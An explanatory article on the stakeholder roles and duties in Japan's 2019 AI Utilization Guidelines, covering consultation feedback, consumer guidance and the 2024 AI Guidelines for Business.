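# Stakeholder roles in Japan's 2019 AI Utilization Guidelines

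## The 2019 guidelines and the roles they define

The AI Utilization Guidelines are a Japanese set of voluntary expectations for people and organisations that use artificial intelligence. The Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議), an expert body under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, published them on 9 August 2019 as *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン*, along with a tentative English summary, *Overview of 2019 Report*. They consist of ten principles, a commentary on each, and a list of roles. The expectations differ between roles, such as a company that sells an AI service, a company that only uses one, and a private person at home. In 2024 two ministries merged the text into the AI Guidelines for Business, which has separate parts for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users.

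### Origin and status

Japan presented a first sketch of principles for AI development when it hosted the G7 information ministers in April 2016. In July 2017 the conference followed it with draft guidelines for AI research and development, meant for international discussion. But a system that learns can keep changing its outputs, and even its program, after it leaves the developer. The conference concluded that people who use such systems, not only developers, have things to look out for, and in July 2018 it issued draft utilization principles for AI service providers, end users and data providers. The 2019 guidelines revise those principles and include advice on how to put each one into practice.

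In March 2019 the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a short set of broad statements under which developers and businesses should write and follow their own AI principles. Firms doing so would need something more concrete to consult, so the conference offered its guidelines as a reference.

The guidelines are soft law, meaning that they are not legally binding. The conference explains in a footnote that nobody should apply the wording literally, as one would a statute. Users do not have to work through all ten principles. They choose the ones that suit their field, purpose and social setting, then decide which measures to take and how far to go. A firm can therefore use its role to identify the passages that concern it, but the role creates no legal duty. Ordinary law still applies, and the conference reminds readers in Japan that they have to comply with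 the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

The ten principles are proper utilization, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, human dignity and individual autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Each is addressed to specific stakeholders. Safety, for example, applies to all "users", while transparency applies only to AI service providers and business users, so readers need to know the definitions to tell whom a principle is for. The guidelines give the reasoning for this division in one of their seven opening "basic philosophies", which the conference translates as "appropriate role assignment among stakeholders with consideration for ability and knowledge on AI". This refers to the ability and knowledge each party can reasonably be expected to have, regardless of what it actually has.

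### The list of roles

The role definitions depend on how the conference defines AI. It defines AI software as software that can change its own output or program during use, by learning from data or by similar means. An AI system is any system that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud system. An AI service provides the functions of an AI system, and an AI-accompanying service maintains an existing system by updating it or training it further. The guidelines cover only systems that can connect to a network.

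The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) pointed out a gap in this definition during a public consultation in June and July 2019. It was one of fifteen respondents, whose submissions the conference published as *「ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書２０１９（案）に関する意見募集」に対して提出された意見* (2019). JEITA raised the case of a trained model that is built into hardware and does not change in use. Such a product seemed to fall outside the definition, and JEITA asked the conference to say so if that was the intention. The August text has the same definition and no such statement. Read strictly, the definition would leave the seller of such a model with no role, which is unlikely to have been the aim.

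The roles themselves form a short tree, in which indentation shows that one role is a kind of another:

- Developer: someone who carries out research and development of AI systems.
- User: anyone who uses an AI system, an AI service or an AI-accompanying service.
  - AI service provider: a user who supplies AI services or AI-accompanying services to others as a business.
  - End user: a user who does not supply such services to others as a business.
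    - Business user: an end user who uses AI in its work. Non-profit professionals and public bodies count.
    - Consumer user: any other end user.
- Data provider: someone who supplies data for training, or otherwise feeding, an AI system that others use.
- Third party: someone whose rights or interests another party's use of AI affects.

A user who supplies AI services to others as a business is an AI service provider. Any other user is a business user if they use AI in their work, and otherwise a consumer user. A contractor who only retrains a client's model is an AI service provider, even without an AI product to sell, because retraining is an AI-accompanying service. A hobbyist who lets friends try a home-made image generator is still a consumer user because they don't supply it as a business. A city office that sorts applications with AI is a business user, since "business" here does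 not depend on profit.

In the 2019 guidelines, "user" includes companies that provide AI services as well as their customers, who are called "end users". For example, a firm that rents out speech recognition to thousands of clients is a user because it uses an AI system to serve them. Whatever the conference asks of "users" therefore applies to service providers too. JEITA thought the principles were hard to follow without these definitions and asked for a footnote where the word first appears, which the final text includes.

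Developers, data providers and third parties are not classed as users. The guidelines define developers mainly to mark the limits of their own scope, because the 2017 draft already covered research and development. The list has no separate category for people whose records go into the training data. They count as third parties if the system's use affects their rights or interests, and otherwise appear only as people whose privacy the other parties should respect.

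### Who operates the system

Separately from the division into business and consumer users, users differ in whether they operate the system or only use it. Operating includes training, and the conference describes it as a sequence of five phases. The operator first plans the system, then builds the AI by collecting and preparing data, training a model and checking it. The remaining phases are fitting the model into a larger system, deploying it, and running it, which includes monitoring, answering enquiries and occasionally shutting it down. A user who does not operate the system has only two phases. Before use, they take in information from the developer or provider. During use, they follow instructions, install updates and, if necessary, stop the system. The conference presents both sequences as typical cases and notes that some teams develop and operate a system at the same time.

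The amount of care the conference expects from end users depends partly on whether they operate the AI system. A business user who does not operate the system may be unable to take the same care as other business users. For example, a small shop that subscribes to a demand-forecasting service cannot inspect the training data. The conference accepts this, but expects such a user to ask the developer or service provider promptly for appropriate measures. A consumer user who does operate a system may have to take the same care as a developer or service provider. These differences do not change whether someone is classed as a business user or a consumer user.

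JEITA could not tell who this operating consumer might be, and asked for a concrete example, measured against the five phases, of someone who operates AI but not as a business. The final list of roles does not give one. An enthusiast who trains a home doorbell camera to recognise the neighbours' faces seems to fit, since that person collects the data, trains the model and runs the result, and can invade other people's privacy much as a company can. But this is a guess at what the conference had in mind. The wording is also tentative, since such a consumer "may" have to meet the higher standard, and the definition does not specify when.

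The guidelines also leave unclear whether a party that carries out only some phases of operation is an operator. Suppose a clinic adds its own records to the training of a model it has bought, and leaves the hosting to the vendor. The clinic probably counts as an operator, because operating includes training. This matters because the guidelines end with tables that match each principle to the phases of use. For these tables, the conference assumed that service providers and business users operate their systems and that consumer users do not. The shop with its subscription does not fit that assumption, so it has to adapt the tables to its own case.

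### One party in several roles

The English overview has a note under the chart of roles: "One individual or enterprise may be included in multiple entities." The Japanese text has a longer footnote, in which the conference calls its classification a typical one, based on parties' different positions in the supply of an AI system or service. It gives the example of a firm that develops and supplies an AI service and also uses it in its own operations. Such a firm is both developer and business user, and should read the 2017 draft and the 2019 guidelines together.

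Read literally, the definitions rule this out. An end user is defined as someone who does not supply AI services to others as a business, so a company with even one AI product on the market could never be a business user. The footnote's example makes sense only if a role belongs to a party's dealings with a particular system or service, not to the party as a whole, though the conference does not put it in those terms.

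In a hypothetical example of these roles, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm, which trained the model on repayment records from a credit bureau. Someone applies to the bank for a loan, and the system produces a score.

The software firm is the developer. If it also hosts the system for the bank, or sells updates and retraining, it is an AI service provider as well. The credit bureau is a data provider. The bank is a business user because it uses AI in its work and supplies loans, not AI services. The applicant is a third party who never uses the system and may not know it exists, but whose score affects whether the bank lends and at what price. Whether the bank operates the system depends on the arrangement. A bank that retrains the model on its own loans and monitors the results is an operator, and the conference expects it to take the full care of a business user.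 A bank that only sends queries to the software firm's servers may not be able to find out why a pattern of refusals looks odd, so it is expected to contact the firm without delay.

If the bank also puts a chatbot on its website, it is an AI service provider for the chatbot, because it supplies an AI service to others as part of its business. If the same applicant asks the chatbot which documents to bring, the applicant is a consumer user of the chatbot but remains a third party to the score. A shopkeeper asking about a loan for the shop would be a business user. If the bank plans to train the chatbot on customers' messages, the definition of a data provider comes close to covering the applicant too, although the conference treats that situation as one of a consumer user whose data others intend to use.

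The conference's draft report for 2019 contained worked examples of the roles, and JEITA objected to several. One example classed a passenger in a self-driving taxi only as an "end user", which left it unclear which principles applied. Another classed an individual with a smart speaker as the end user, and the family at home and any visitors as third parties. JEITA replied that the two roles can't be told apart because families talk to the speaker as well, and suggested describing the end user as the person who installs the device. The definitions do give a consistent answer if they are applied to each act separately, though it doesn't help much in deciding what to tell the household. For example, a daughter is a consumer user when she asks the speaker for the weather, and a third party when it picks up her conversation while her father is using it.

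### What changed after the spring drafts

The conference's April draft, *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン案* (2019), already had every role in the final list, arranged in the same hierarchy. Most of the later changes are small. In April, a business user who did not operate the system was "required" to ask the developer or provider for an appropriate response. In the May draft of *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン* (2019), the conference only expected this, and in August it added the word "promptly". The footnote on overlapping roles dates from May. The conference also removed the words "including learning" from the note on consumers who operate AI, which made no practical difference because it still counts training as part of operating.

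Two changes concern who bears responsibility. The basic philosophy on roles at first called on each individual user to play a part suited to the knowledge that could be expected of them. The final version aims for a proper division of roles among all stakeholders, including developers and data providers. The accountability principle, by contrast, placed responsibility on more users. In April it applied to AI service providers and business users, and in May to all users. JEITA asked the conference to restore the narrower wording, arguing that consumers had only a supplementary part in the principle, but the conference kept the wider wording.

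The most substantive change was the removal of one word from the definition of third parties. The April draft defined them as people whose rights or interests AI affects "incidentally" when others use it. That fits a passer-by in the path of a delivery robot, but it fits the loan applicant badly, because a credit score affects the applicant by design. A bank could have argued that its applicants were not third parties. The conference dropped the word in May, and the August definition plainly covers the applicant.

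## What providers, business users and data providers are asked to do

In each of the ten principles, the conference states which roles it addresses. The table below follows the Japanese text, *AI利活用ガイドライン* (2019), and splits "user" into the three roles it covers.

| Principle | AI service providers | Business users | Consumer users | Data providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper utilization | yes | yes | yes | no |
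| Data quality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Collaboration | yes | yes | network risks only | yes |
| Safety | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Security | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fairness | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Transparency | yes | yes | no | no |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | no |

Service providers and business users appear in every row of the table, and data providers appear in five. Transparency is the only principle that applies to just service providers and business users. Developers and third parties have no column because they are not asked to do anything under any of the principles.

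The commentary divides the ten principles into 27 points, which assign some roles slightly differently. The proper utilization principle leaves out data providers, but under one of its points the conference expects them to help prevent accidents and security or privacy breaches, and to help deal with any that happen. That includes sharing information, stopping and restoring the system, finding the cause and preventing a repeat. Under the collaboration principle, the commentary makes only service providers responsible for ensuring that AI systems can connect and work together, although the principle's headline is broader. All but two of the 27 points apply jointly to service providers and business users, and eight of those also apply to data providers.

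### Duties that service providers and business users share

Both groups should use a system within a proper scope and in a proper manner. To do so, they need to understand what kind of system it is, what it can do and what they want it for. The conference expects them to draw on the developer's explanations.

They should also involve human judgement in deciding whether and how to use an AI system's output, where this is necessary and possible. The annex that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published with the guidelines lists five things to weigh:

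- the rights and interests at stake for end users and others whom the output affects, and what those people want
- how reliable the system's judgement is compared with a person's
- how much time a person would have to decide
- the ability one can expect of the user who makes the decision
- how much protection the matter calls for, for example whether people handle applications individually or AI handles them in bulk

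The fairness principle adds three situations that favour human judgement: when the future is hard to predict statistically, when the decision needs a convincing reason, and when the training data may contain social bias that could lead to discrimination by race, creed or sex. The annex gives staff appraisals as an example of the first two, because an employee's productivity changes over time, some relevant information is never recorded, and the firm should be able to explain the rating.

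For the bank in the earlier example, most of these criteria favour having a loan officer review the score. But the criteria are not weighted, and the Japanese Bankers Association wanted firmer ones. In its published response to the 2019 consultation, it suggested asking whether the end user would lose money or whether the output affects the acceptance of an application. The August text included neither test. The association also asked whether involving a person was supposed to make a decision fair, since people are not always fair.

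The conference did not settle that question, but it recognised a related problem: people with the final say may in practice become unable to disagree with the system. It proposed deciding beforehand which items the person has to judge, and giving that person explanations from a system that can produce them. It also suggested checking the output with a second AI system, or changing the input slightly to see how the first system's output changes.

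Because accuracy can fall after a system goes into service, the conference expects users to set an accuracy standard in advance and retrain the system if accuracy drops below it. When setting the standard, they should consider how large and how frequent violations of people's rights could be, the state of the technology, and the cost of maintaining accuracy. "Accuracy" here also covers whether the system produces violent language or hate speech. This passage falls under a point also addressed to data providers, but they usually cannot measure the system's accuracy after handing over their records.

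Safety duties mostly concern AI that acts through actuators, parts that turn a signal into movement, such as a brake or a robot arm. Where such a system could harm people or property, service providers and business users should inspect and update it. They should also design the whole system to fail safely if the AI does something unexpected. The ministry's annex gives nearly identical response plans for physical harm and security breaches. The first steps are to go back to an earlier version or switch to a substitute, stop the system or cut it off from the network if possible, establish what happened, and report it. The plans then call for compensation, with insurance to make it easier, and for an independent body to investigate serious damage. The plan for a privacy breach is to erase the information, or ask whoever now stores it to do so, and to update the algorithm.

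Service providers and business users should keep logs of inputs and outputs to find the cause of an accident and to check whether end users are misusing the system. They have to decide how often and how precisely to record, how long to keep the logs, and how much to disclose. More logging costs more and increases security and privacy risks, but according to the annex, systems that can hurt people may still need more of it.

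Explainability matters most where a system could seriously affect someone's rights or interests. Those in the two roles should work out what explanation is needed and then choose a method. They could adopt a model that people can read directly, or approximate an opaque model with a readable one. They could also show which features or training examples led to an output, keep track of where the data came from, or vary the inputs and watch the outputs. None of this requires publishing the algorithm, source code or training data. According to the annex, a more explainable model may be less accurate and cost more.

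The guidelines cover fairness in the most technical detail. Service providers and business users should identify the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, choose a fairness criterion, and build it into the learning algorithm as a constraint. The annex describes three criteria for groups. The first requires removing the sensitive attribute from the data, the second, demographic parity, requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, and the third, equalized odds, requires the same error rates in each group. The annex also describes two criteria for individuals, under which people with the same or similar non-sensitive attributes should get the same or similar predictions.

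The annex's example of equalized odds doesn't match its definition. A footnote about hiring describes the criterion as making the predicted hiring rates of men and women match the actual ones. Suppose a firm had hired 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A model could pick the same 60 men but a different group of 40 women, most of whom the firm hadn't hired. It would satisfy the footnote but have very unequal error rates for men and women. A firm following the footnote could therefore wrongly believe it had met the standard. The bankers' association had asked how closely error rates should match, but the annex sets no level.

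Some shared duties apply only to particular uses. Service providers and business users should take measures against AI manipulating consumers' decisions or emotions, or making them too dependent on it. If they link AI to a person's brain or body, they should consult the debate in bioethics. If they use AI for profiling in ways that could seriously affect people, they should consider what could go wrong, such as a profile being false or a person being marked down for traits shared with a group. They should also follow standard data formats and protocols. Before connecting their systems to others, they should analyse the risks and share the results with the other party.

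### The usage policy

The most concrete duty that service providers and business users share comes under accountability. They should publish a policy on their use of AI if its judgements directly affect consumer users or third parties. The policy should state that they use AI (naming the function or technology if possible), how and how widely they use it, what the risks are, and whom to contact. The annex suggests a notice saying roughly that a deep learning model makes the determination in a given service and that nobody can guarantee it will always work as intended.

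Usually it is enough to publish the policy and notify people who ask. If the system could seriously affect someone's rights or interests, the conference expects notice even if no one asks. Notice or publication should come before use begins, and again when the system's behaviour changes or its use ends, especially if the change alters the risks.

Under a footnote, publication is desirable but not necessarily required where AI is only an analytical tool for human thinking, or where it drafts a decision and there is a real guarantee that a person makes the final one. The bank could rely on this exception if its loan officers actually weigh the score against other evidence, but not if they approve whatever the score recommends, even if they sign every file. The conference gives no test for distinguishing the two cases. Records of how often officers depart from the score would help, but a low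 rate could also mean that the score is good.

### Duties of a single role

Service providers should offer their AI services on fair terms, which the conference does not define further, and give users timely information. This information covers the service's purpose, benefits and risks, how users can check that they are using it properly, and what updates and repairs are available. Checking is particularly important when a system updates itself. Ideally, providers should give this information before use. If they can't, they should have a way of handling feedback that is suited to the risk.

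Besides interoperability, service providers should offer end users services for keeping the system secure, and share information about past accidents and incidents. The text also recommends providing updates, warning of faults that haven't yet been fixed, and checking customers' reliability before supplying dangerous systems. These recommendations have no grammatical subject in Japanese, but they concern supplying a system, so they seem to fit service providers best. Updates can also cause problems. In the conference's example, one appliance in a home receives new software, and its decisions no longer fit those of the other appliances or the household robot that coordinates them.

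Data providers are responsible mainly for the data they supply. They should pay attention to its accuracy and completeness, use standard formats for its structure and meaning, and consider whether it represents the population it comes from. The conference changed the annex's definition of representativeness to "the degree to which" a sample accurately reflects the population, as an individual respondent had proposed. The main text still describes it as a sample not distorting the population, which sounds like something data either has or lacks.

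A data provider's privacy duties continue after it hands over the data. It needs to know who is using the personal data it supplied and how, and should see to matters such as deletion. Data providers should also work with service providers and business users to set up systems that stop AI from passing personal data to outsiders without consent. They should warn consumers that bad training data can create security weaknesses, for example when someone mixes in mislabelled examples. A company that sells records to a software firm may have no contact with consumers, so the credit bureau in the earlier example would probably have to pass its warnings through the software firm or the bank.

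Public bodies count as business users, so all the shared duties apply to them. Under transparency, the conference also asks them to ensure explainability in view of the rule of law, open administration and due process. The city office that sorts applications with AI therefore has partly constitutional reasons to explain an outcome, whereas the reasons the guidelines give for companies are users' understanding and peace of mind. The ministry's annex suggests that public bodies involve social minorities in designing the algorithm. It also suggests that they explain which data they included or left out, the policy choices behind the design, the expected effects on society and the method of audit, and that they sign contracts limiting what a developer or service provider may keep secret.

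### Duties by phase

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a table that matches the 27 points to the phases an operator goes through, from building the AI to running it. Data quality is a concern during building. Logging, safety and security measures start when the model is integrated into a larger system, and cooperation on incidents starts at deployment. The points on human judgement, algorithmic bias and the usage policy apply from building through operation.

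The table has no column for the planning phase, so it assigns no duties there. This is odd, because operators set the system's purpose during planning, and that purpose is supposed to determine which principles matter. The table also places explainability only in the building phase, although people tend to want explanations once the system is making decisions about them. Explainability is probably placed there because the choice of model largely determines what anyone can explain later. Accuracy standards also fall under building, as part of data quality, but an operator discovers a drop in accuracy during operation and then has to return to earlier steps.

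JEITA, the electronics industry association, asked the conference to check the draft table for gaps and show which duties were more important. The final version still uses only circles of equal weight. The conference explains in a footnote that the table shows when to consider a point, while purpose and social context determine whether to consider it and how far to go.

The consumer table's phases, "before use" and "use", are a better fit for business users who don't operate their system, but the table's rows for logs and explainability are blank. A shop that subscribes to a forecasting service and follows it would find no transparency duties, even though transparency is one of the principles for business users.

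### The self-driving case

The guidelines come with two worked cases, one on a camera system that judges from images whether a person might commit a crime and the other on autonomous driving. The Conference toward AI Network Society arranged the driving case by phase in both its English overview and the Japanese annex.

While building the system, those responsible should make the whole vehicle safe, since the AI alone may not be, and take reasonable measures against hacking. At deployment, they should explain what will happen after a safety failure or security breach, and under what conditions control passes from the AI to a human. During operation, they should provide updates and be able to explain an accident. The vehicles also need common data formats and protocols to negotiate with each other on the road, and someone must consider how a fault in one vehicle could spread through the system.

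The annex shows how part of the safety design could work. Normally, an AI system uses images of the surroundings to decide whether the car should drive or stop, and sends its decision to a control system that operates the car. A separate system has a kill switch. If a person notices danger and presses it, the control system brings the car to a safe stop without relying on the AI's judgement.

If a system is meant to pass control to a person under certain conditions, the conference states that it must be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover. This wording is stronger than the "expected" used in most of the guidelines. The service provider should also explain to end users beforehand when and how the handover happens, and give them any training they need. For example, if a delivery company buys vans with such a system, the supplier of the driving service should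 make sure the company's drivers know when and how to take over.

But the conference does not say who is responsible at any of the three stages, or who should decide. One individual had asked it who would be to blame for a crash, listing seven candidates: the driver, the phone company, the internet provider, the manufacturer, the dealer, the operating company and the insurer. The conference listed the general question of how to share responsibility once AI risks materialise among the issues it still had to study.

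### Dividing the shared work

The same gap affects most of the duties that service providers and business users share. In the bank example, both the software firm hosting the credit-scoring system and the bank using it should keep logs, set an accuracy standard and plan for incidents, but the guidelines have no rule for dividing this work. A sensible split would be for the firm to record every input and output and the bank to record what its officers did with the scores, but each could also assume that the other is keeping the records. The proper utilization principle calls for a proper assignment of roles "among users", but its three points, on the scope of use, human judgement and cooperation, don't explain how to make that assignment. The guidelines offer only the basic philosophy that roles should follow the ability and knowledge one can expect of each party. This probably gives the software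 firm more of the technical work, though how much more is unclear.

The conference also tells business users to rely on information from developers and others when they decide on the scope of use, safety measures and network risks. JEITA pointed out that a company combining several AI services may leave the original developer's warnings out of what it tells its own customers, who then learn of only some of the risks. The final text asks service providers and business users to share information about risks with whoever they connect to, so it covers only direct connections. The conference listed what information stakeholders should share, and how, as a subject for future study.

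It generally answers such problems by describing the guidelines as a menu from which each user selects. Business groups wanted the document to make this clearer. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, complained through its AI task force that listing every item together suggested that all were necessary and could discourage companies from using AI. It asked for a minimum set of items for everyone and further items for each field, with fairness, accountability and transparency close to obligatory for certain uses. Fujitsu proposed calling the document a reference and adding use cases.

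The conference agreed to add the subtitle "practical reference for AI utilization", according to *報告書2019（案）に対する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方（概要）* (2019), a summary of its replies to public comments. It also replied that its draft report already noted the international importance of fairness, accountability and transparency. The final guidelines have no minimum set.

Free selection makes sense for a text that covers both film recommendations and self-driving cars, but it makes shared work harder to divide because each party selects for itself. The bank may decide that it needs to explain refusals, while the software firm, which built the model and chose how readable it is, decides that explainability matters less than accuracy. Both would be using the guidelines as intended, but the bank would have no explanation to give the applicant. The bank could require explanations in its contract with the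 firm, but the conference suggests such terms only to public bodies.

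## What consumers are asked to do and what third parties are owed

In the 2019 guidelines, the conference asks less of people who use AI privately than of businesses. In the commentary on each principle, the points for consumers come after those for the other roles, under the label 参考 ("for reference"). The conference also uses softer wording for consumers, usually calling an action "desirable" (望ましい) where it "expects" (期待される) the same of a business.

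Of the 27 points in the commentary, 22 have a consumer note. The five without one include all three points under the transparency principle, so the conference does not suggest that consumers keep logs or explain a system's outputs. Consumers who operate a system themselves, such as the doorbell enthusiast in the earlier example, may have to take as much care as a service provider, but they have no note on logging.

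The guidelines use firmer wording for consumers only on privacy. Two notes state plainly that consumer users respect the privacy of third parties, both when they use AI and when they collect data to train their own system. The conference uses the same plain verb for businesses and does not explain the firmer wording.

### What the consumer notes contain

Many of the notes describe careful everyday use. Before using a system, consumers should learn its purpose, benefits and risks, and any skills it requires. While using it, they should check now and then that they are still using it properly, install updates, and have it inspected or repaired. If something goes wrong, or seems about to, they should tell the developer and the service provider.

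The guidelines ask consumers who have the final say over an AI system's output to learn enough to judge it. If a machine can hand control back to a person, consumers should learn how the handover works and who is responsible before, during and after it. Those who train their own system should check the data for errors and malicious entries.

Under three of the points, the conference also says consumers should report any doubts about security to the developer, service provider or data provider. Under four others, it uses an identical sentence to advise consumers who doubt a result to ask the developer, service provider or business user about it where necessary. Two of those four points belong to the fairness principle, although its headline does not mention consumers.

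Under a separate note on profiling, consumers should bear in mind that a company may be profiling them, consider whether it is using their information correctly, and check with the company if necessary. For example, a driver who gets a surprisingly high insurance quote could ask the insurer whether it profiled their driving and what data it used.

In a few notes, the AI Utilization Guidelines say that consumers should not become so attached to a pet robot or similar AI that they carelessly give it highly confidential information, whether their own or someone else's. Consumers should also recognise that AI may manipulate their decisions and feelings, and that they may come to depend on it too much. People who use AI linked to their brain or body should be aware that it could affect their autonomy.

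### When the information does not arrive

Fourteen of the 22 notes rely on information or arrangements from developers, service providers or data providers. Most of the other eight are requests for consumers to respect other people or to raise questions.

The conference makes this dependence explicit in four of the fourteen notes. For example, consumers are asked to keep in mind what to do after a security breach only if the developer or service provider has told them. Other notes still apply without such information but are harder to follow. A car owner cannot learn who is responsible during a handover if the companies involved have not settled it.

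The conference suggests no clear remedy. It expects business users who do not operate their system to ask the developer or service provider for appropriate measures, but none of its notes for consumers recommends asking for missing information. Consumers can still question a doubtful result, though someone who knows little about a system may not recognise one.

Consumers lack some of the information they need for their role, and part of it would have to come from developers, whose work falls outside the 2019 guidelines. In its English overview, the Conference toward AI Network Society listed how developers might voluntarily inform users as a subject for future study.

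### What third parties are owed

The conference asks nothing of third parties, even in a reference note, and mentions them only as people whom others should protect or inform. Under the safety principle, all users, including consumers, should take care that AI does not harm third parties or their property through actuators. Under the privacy principle, service providers and business users should respect third parties' privacy, plan for breaches and tell them about those plans. Where AI directly affects third parties, the published usage policy should state that a firm is using AI and whom they can contact.

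The conference says businesses should tell both end users and third parties how they will respond to a privacy breach, but for physical harm and security breaches it mentions only consumer users. A pedestrian who shares the pavement with a delivery robot might therefore not know what its operator plans to do after a collision. The conference may have left out third parties here because an operator cannot know in advance who will walk past, although it could publish the plan.

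Third parties are also owed accountability, which the conference defines in a footnote. A user is accountable if it can take suitable measures to gain the understanding of the people a judgement affects. It must first make clear who is responsible. The measures include explaining the judgement's meaning and the legitimate reasons for it, and paying compensation where necessary. The official English translation misleadingly says "after clarifying with the person responsible", which omits the requirement to identify that person.

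In the bank example, accountability would mean that the loan applicant could find out who is responsible for the decision and why the bank refused the loan. If a faulty score had caused a loss, the bank should also be able to compensate the applicant where necessary. An explanation would not meet the definition if nobody took responsibility. But the principle only calls for users to "make efforts" to be accountable, and the definition does not specify when compensation is necessary or how much is enough.

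The principle also covers consumers, and the note on consumers calls for accountability that matches their knowledge and ability. The conference gives no example, but a father whose smart speaker records a visitor could reasonably explain what happened and delete the recording.

### Who pays for harm

The guidelines are soft law, so neither consumers nor third parties can enforce them in court. To sue the bank, the applicant would need a basis in ordinary law, such as a contract or tort (civil liability for wrongful harm).

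The conference left the sharing of responsibility and the protection of users, for example through insurance, for later study. The overview's item on protection mentions only users. Third parties appear to benefit from insurance mainly through the annex's accident response plans.

In April 2026 another ministry, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), set out in *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026) how existing civil liability rules could apply when AI contributes to an accident. It concentrated on harm to third parties and on tort, including product liability, because these rules apply where no contract settles the matter. METI found few court decisions and no agreed view, and thought uncertainty about responsibility was making some organisations hesitate to adopt AI.

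METI's guide works through hypothetical cases. The English version covers autonomous mobile robots and AI used for visual inspection, and includes a supplementary discussion of AI agents and a separate chapter on evidence and procedure. An injured pedestrian could learn more about how a claim might go from this guide than from the 2019 guidelines. But the guide interprets existing law and creates no new right to compensation.

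### The Consumer Affairs Agency's working group

The Consumer Affairs Agency turned the consumer role into more practical advice. In December 2019, it began the Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization, which set up a working group to examine how consumers relate to AI in daily life and what they need to use it safely. In its *AI Working Group Report* (2020), the working group noted that the 2019 guidelines included messages for consumers, but found that few documents of this kind linked their advice to specific actions.

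The agency also wanted to avoid frightening people, arguing that consumers put off AI by warnings would miss out on its benefits. Its material therefore promotes AI use as well as caution, which affects how it presents the risks.

In the working group's survey of consumers, about 32% had used AI for voice recognition or communication, but only 4% had knowingly gone through an AI-based examination, such as a loan check. Another 12.6% did not know whether an examination they had gone through involved AI. These people have little reason to query a result as an AI judgement, so the consumer notes are of limited use to them unless the business tells them that AI was involved.

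Concerns about data were the most common. Of 36,972 respondents, 52.9% felt insecure about how companies protect personal data, and 43.1% worried that companies would use it for other purposes. Fewer were concerned that results might be wrong or biased (29.6%) or that the basis for them was unclear (21.3%). Respondents also asked for explanations in plain Japanese, especially for older people.

The working group examined legal remedies through hypothetical cases. If a product with AI damages household goods, the owner may have a claim under the Product Liability Act or the Civil Code. A person who buys something unsuitable on an AI system's recommendation may be able to cancel the contract under consumer law or because of a mistake. In the privacy case, where a smart speaker sends a conversation to an outsider, the person recorded will find it difficult to stop the use of the data or claim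 damages unless someone obtained it illegally or used it beyond what its purpose required.

The Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization also found that consumers who are asked to report faults struggle to work out whom to tell, because developers, manufacturers and service providers may all be involved in one product. The working group wanted this difficulty removed. It also called on businesses to be clear about the data they collect, and recommended ways for people to erase their past data and learn the basis for AI decisions.

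### The handbook and later work

The working group's discussions led to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *AI Utilization Handbook* (2020), which explains in simple terms how AI works and gives checkpoints for smart speakers, smart household appliances, health advice and loan examinations.

Much of the handbook's advice is more concrete than the 2019 notes. Owners of smart speakers should consider requiring a password for purchases and switching the device off when visitors come. The handbook recommends switching it off to stop the speaker reacting to other voices, but doing so also protects the visitors' privacy. People with a robot vacuum cleaner should read the manual to find out what to remove from the floor. Users of health apps should talk to a doctor about any health problems and remember that people tend to trust automated results too readily.

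The advice on loans is weaker. The agency tells applicants to consider whether they can afford the repayments, since an AI examination may approve people whom a conventional one would have refused. It explains to those who receive no reasons for a decision that lenders often do not disclose details, and suggests checking the lender's general approach to examinations or considering a different service. Under the 2019 guidelines, by contrast, a bank should make its results explainable when they could seriously affect someone.

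The *AI Utilization Handbook* advises consumers who have a problem to contact the manufacturer or service provider first and, if that fails, to call 188, a national hotline that directs callers to local consumer offices. For purchases through an online mall, they should contact the seller and then the mall operator. For a smartphone app, they should contact the app provider and then the company behind the operating system. The handbook adds that the owner of a defective robot with AI may be legally entitled to compensation, but for a program alone it mentions only that the manufacturer may offer some.

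The agency advises consumers not to withhold all their data, because AI services need good data to work well. It says they should read the privacy policy, adjust their settings and decide whether they trust the company. One way to judge this is to check whether the company has published an AI policy, so the principles that firms write for themselves are also useful to consumers.

The agency added an edition on generative AI in May 2024. That March, the Consumer Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office, had held a session on AI and consumer protection with officials from the agency and several ministries, according to 内閣府消費者委員会's *消費者委員会本会議（第427回）議事録* (2024).

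In November 2026 an expert panel of the commission considered a draft outline for a report on how AI influences consumers' decisions. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を* (2026), the outline emphasised safeguards that are in place beforehand and do not depend on consumers realising they have been harmed. The 2019 guidelines relied more on consumers' awareness. To counter manipulation, they suggested warnings to users, action by the system's developers, and support for education. Warnings and education help only if consumers can recognise manipulation when it happens.

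## How the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business regrouped the roles

On 19 April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issued the AI Guidelines for Business. Like the 2019 guidelines they replaced, the new guidelines are soft law. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), they merged three texts: MIC's 2017 guidelines on AI research and development, its 2019 guidelines, and METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, last updated in 2022. Generative AI had spread quickly, and in May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council had said the existing guidelines needed revision.

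### Three roles, all for businesses

Unlike the 2019 guidelines, the 2024 guidelines include developers but address only businesses, a term that covers public bodies too. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) has three definitions:

- AI developer: a business that develops AI systems or researches AI.
- AI provider: a business that builds an AI system into an application, product, existing system or business process, and supplies it as a service to AI business users and sometimes to non-business users.
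- AI business user: a business that uses an AI system or AI service in its activities.

Under the 2024 guidelines, a business can have several roles, and a department can have its own. This avoids the difficulty the 2019 guidelines had with firms that both supply and use AI.

| 2019 role | 2024 role | Do the 2024 guidelines address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (covered by the 2017 draft) | AI developer | yes |
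| AI service provider | AI provider | yes |
| Business user | AI business user | yes |
| Consumer user | Non-business user | no |
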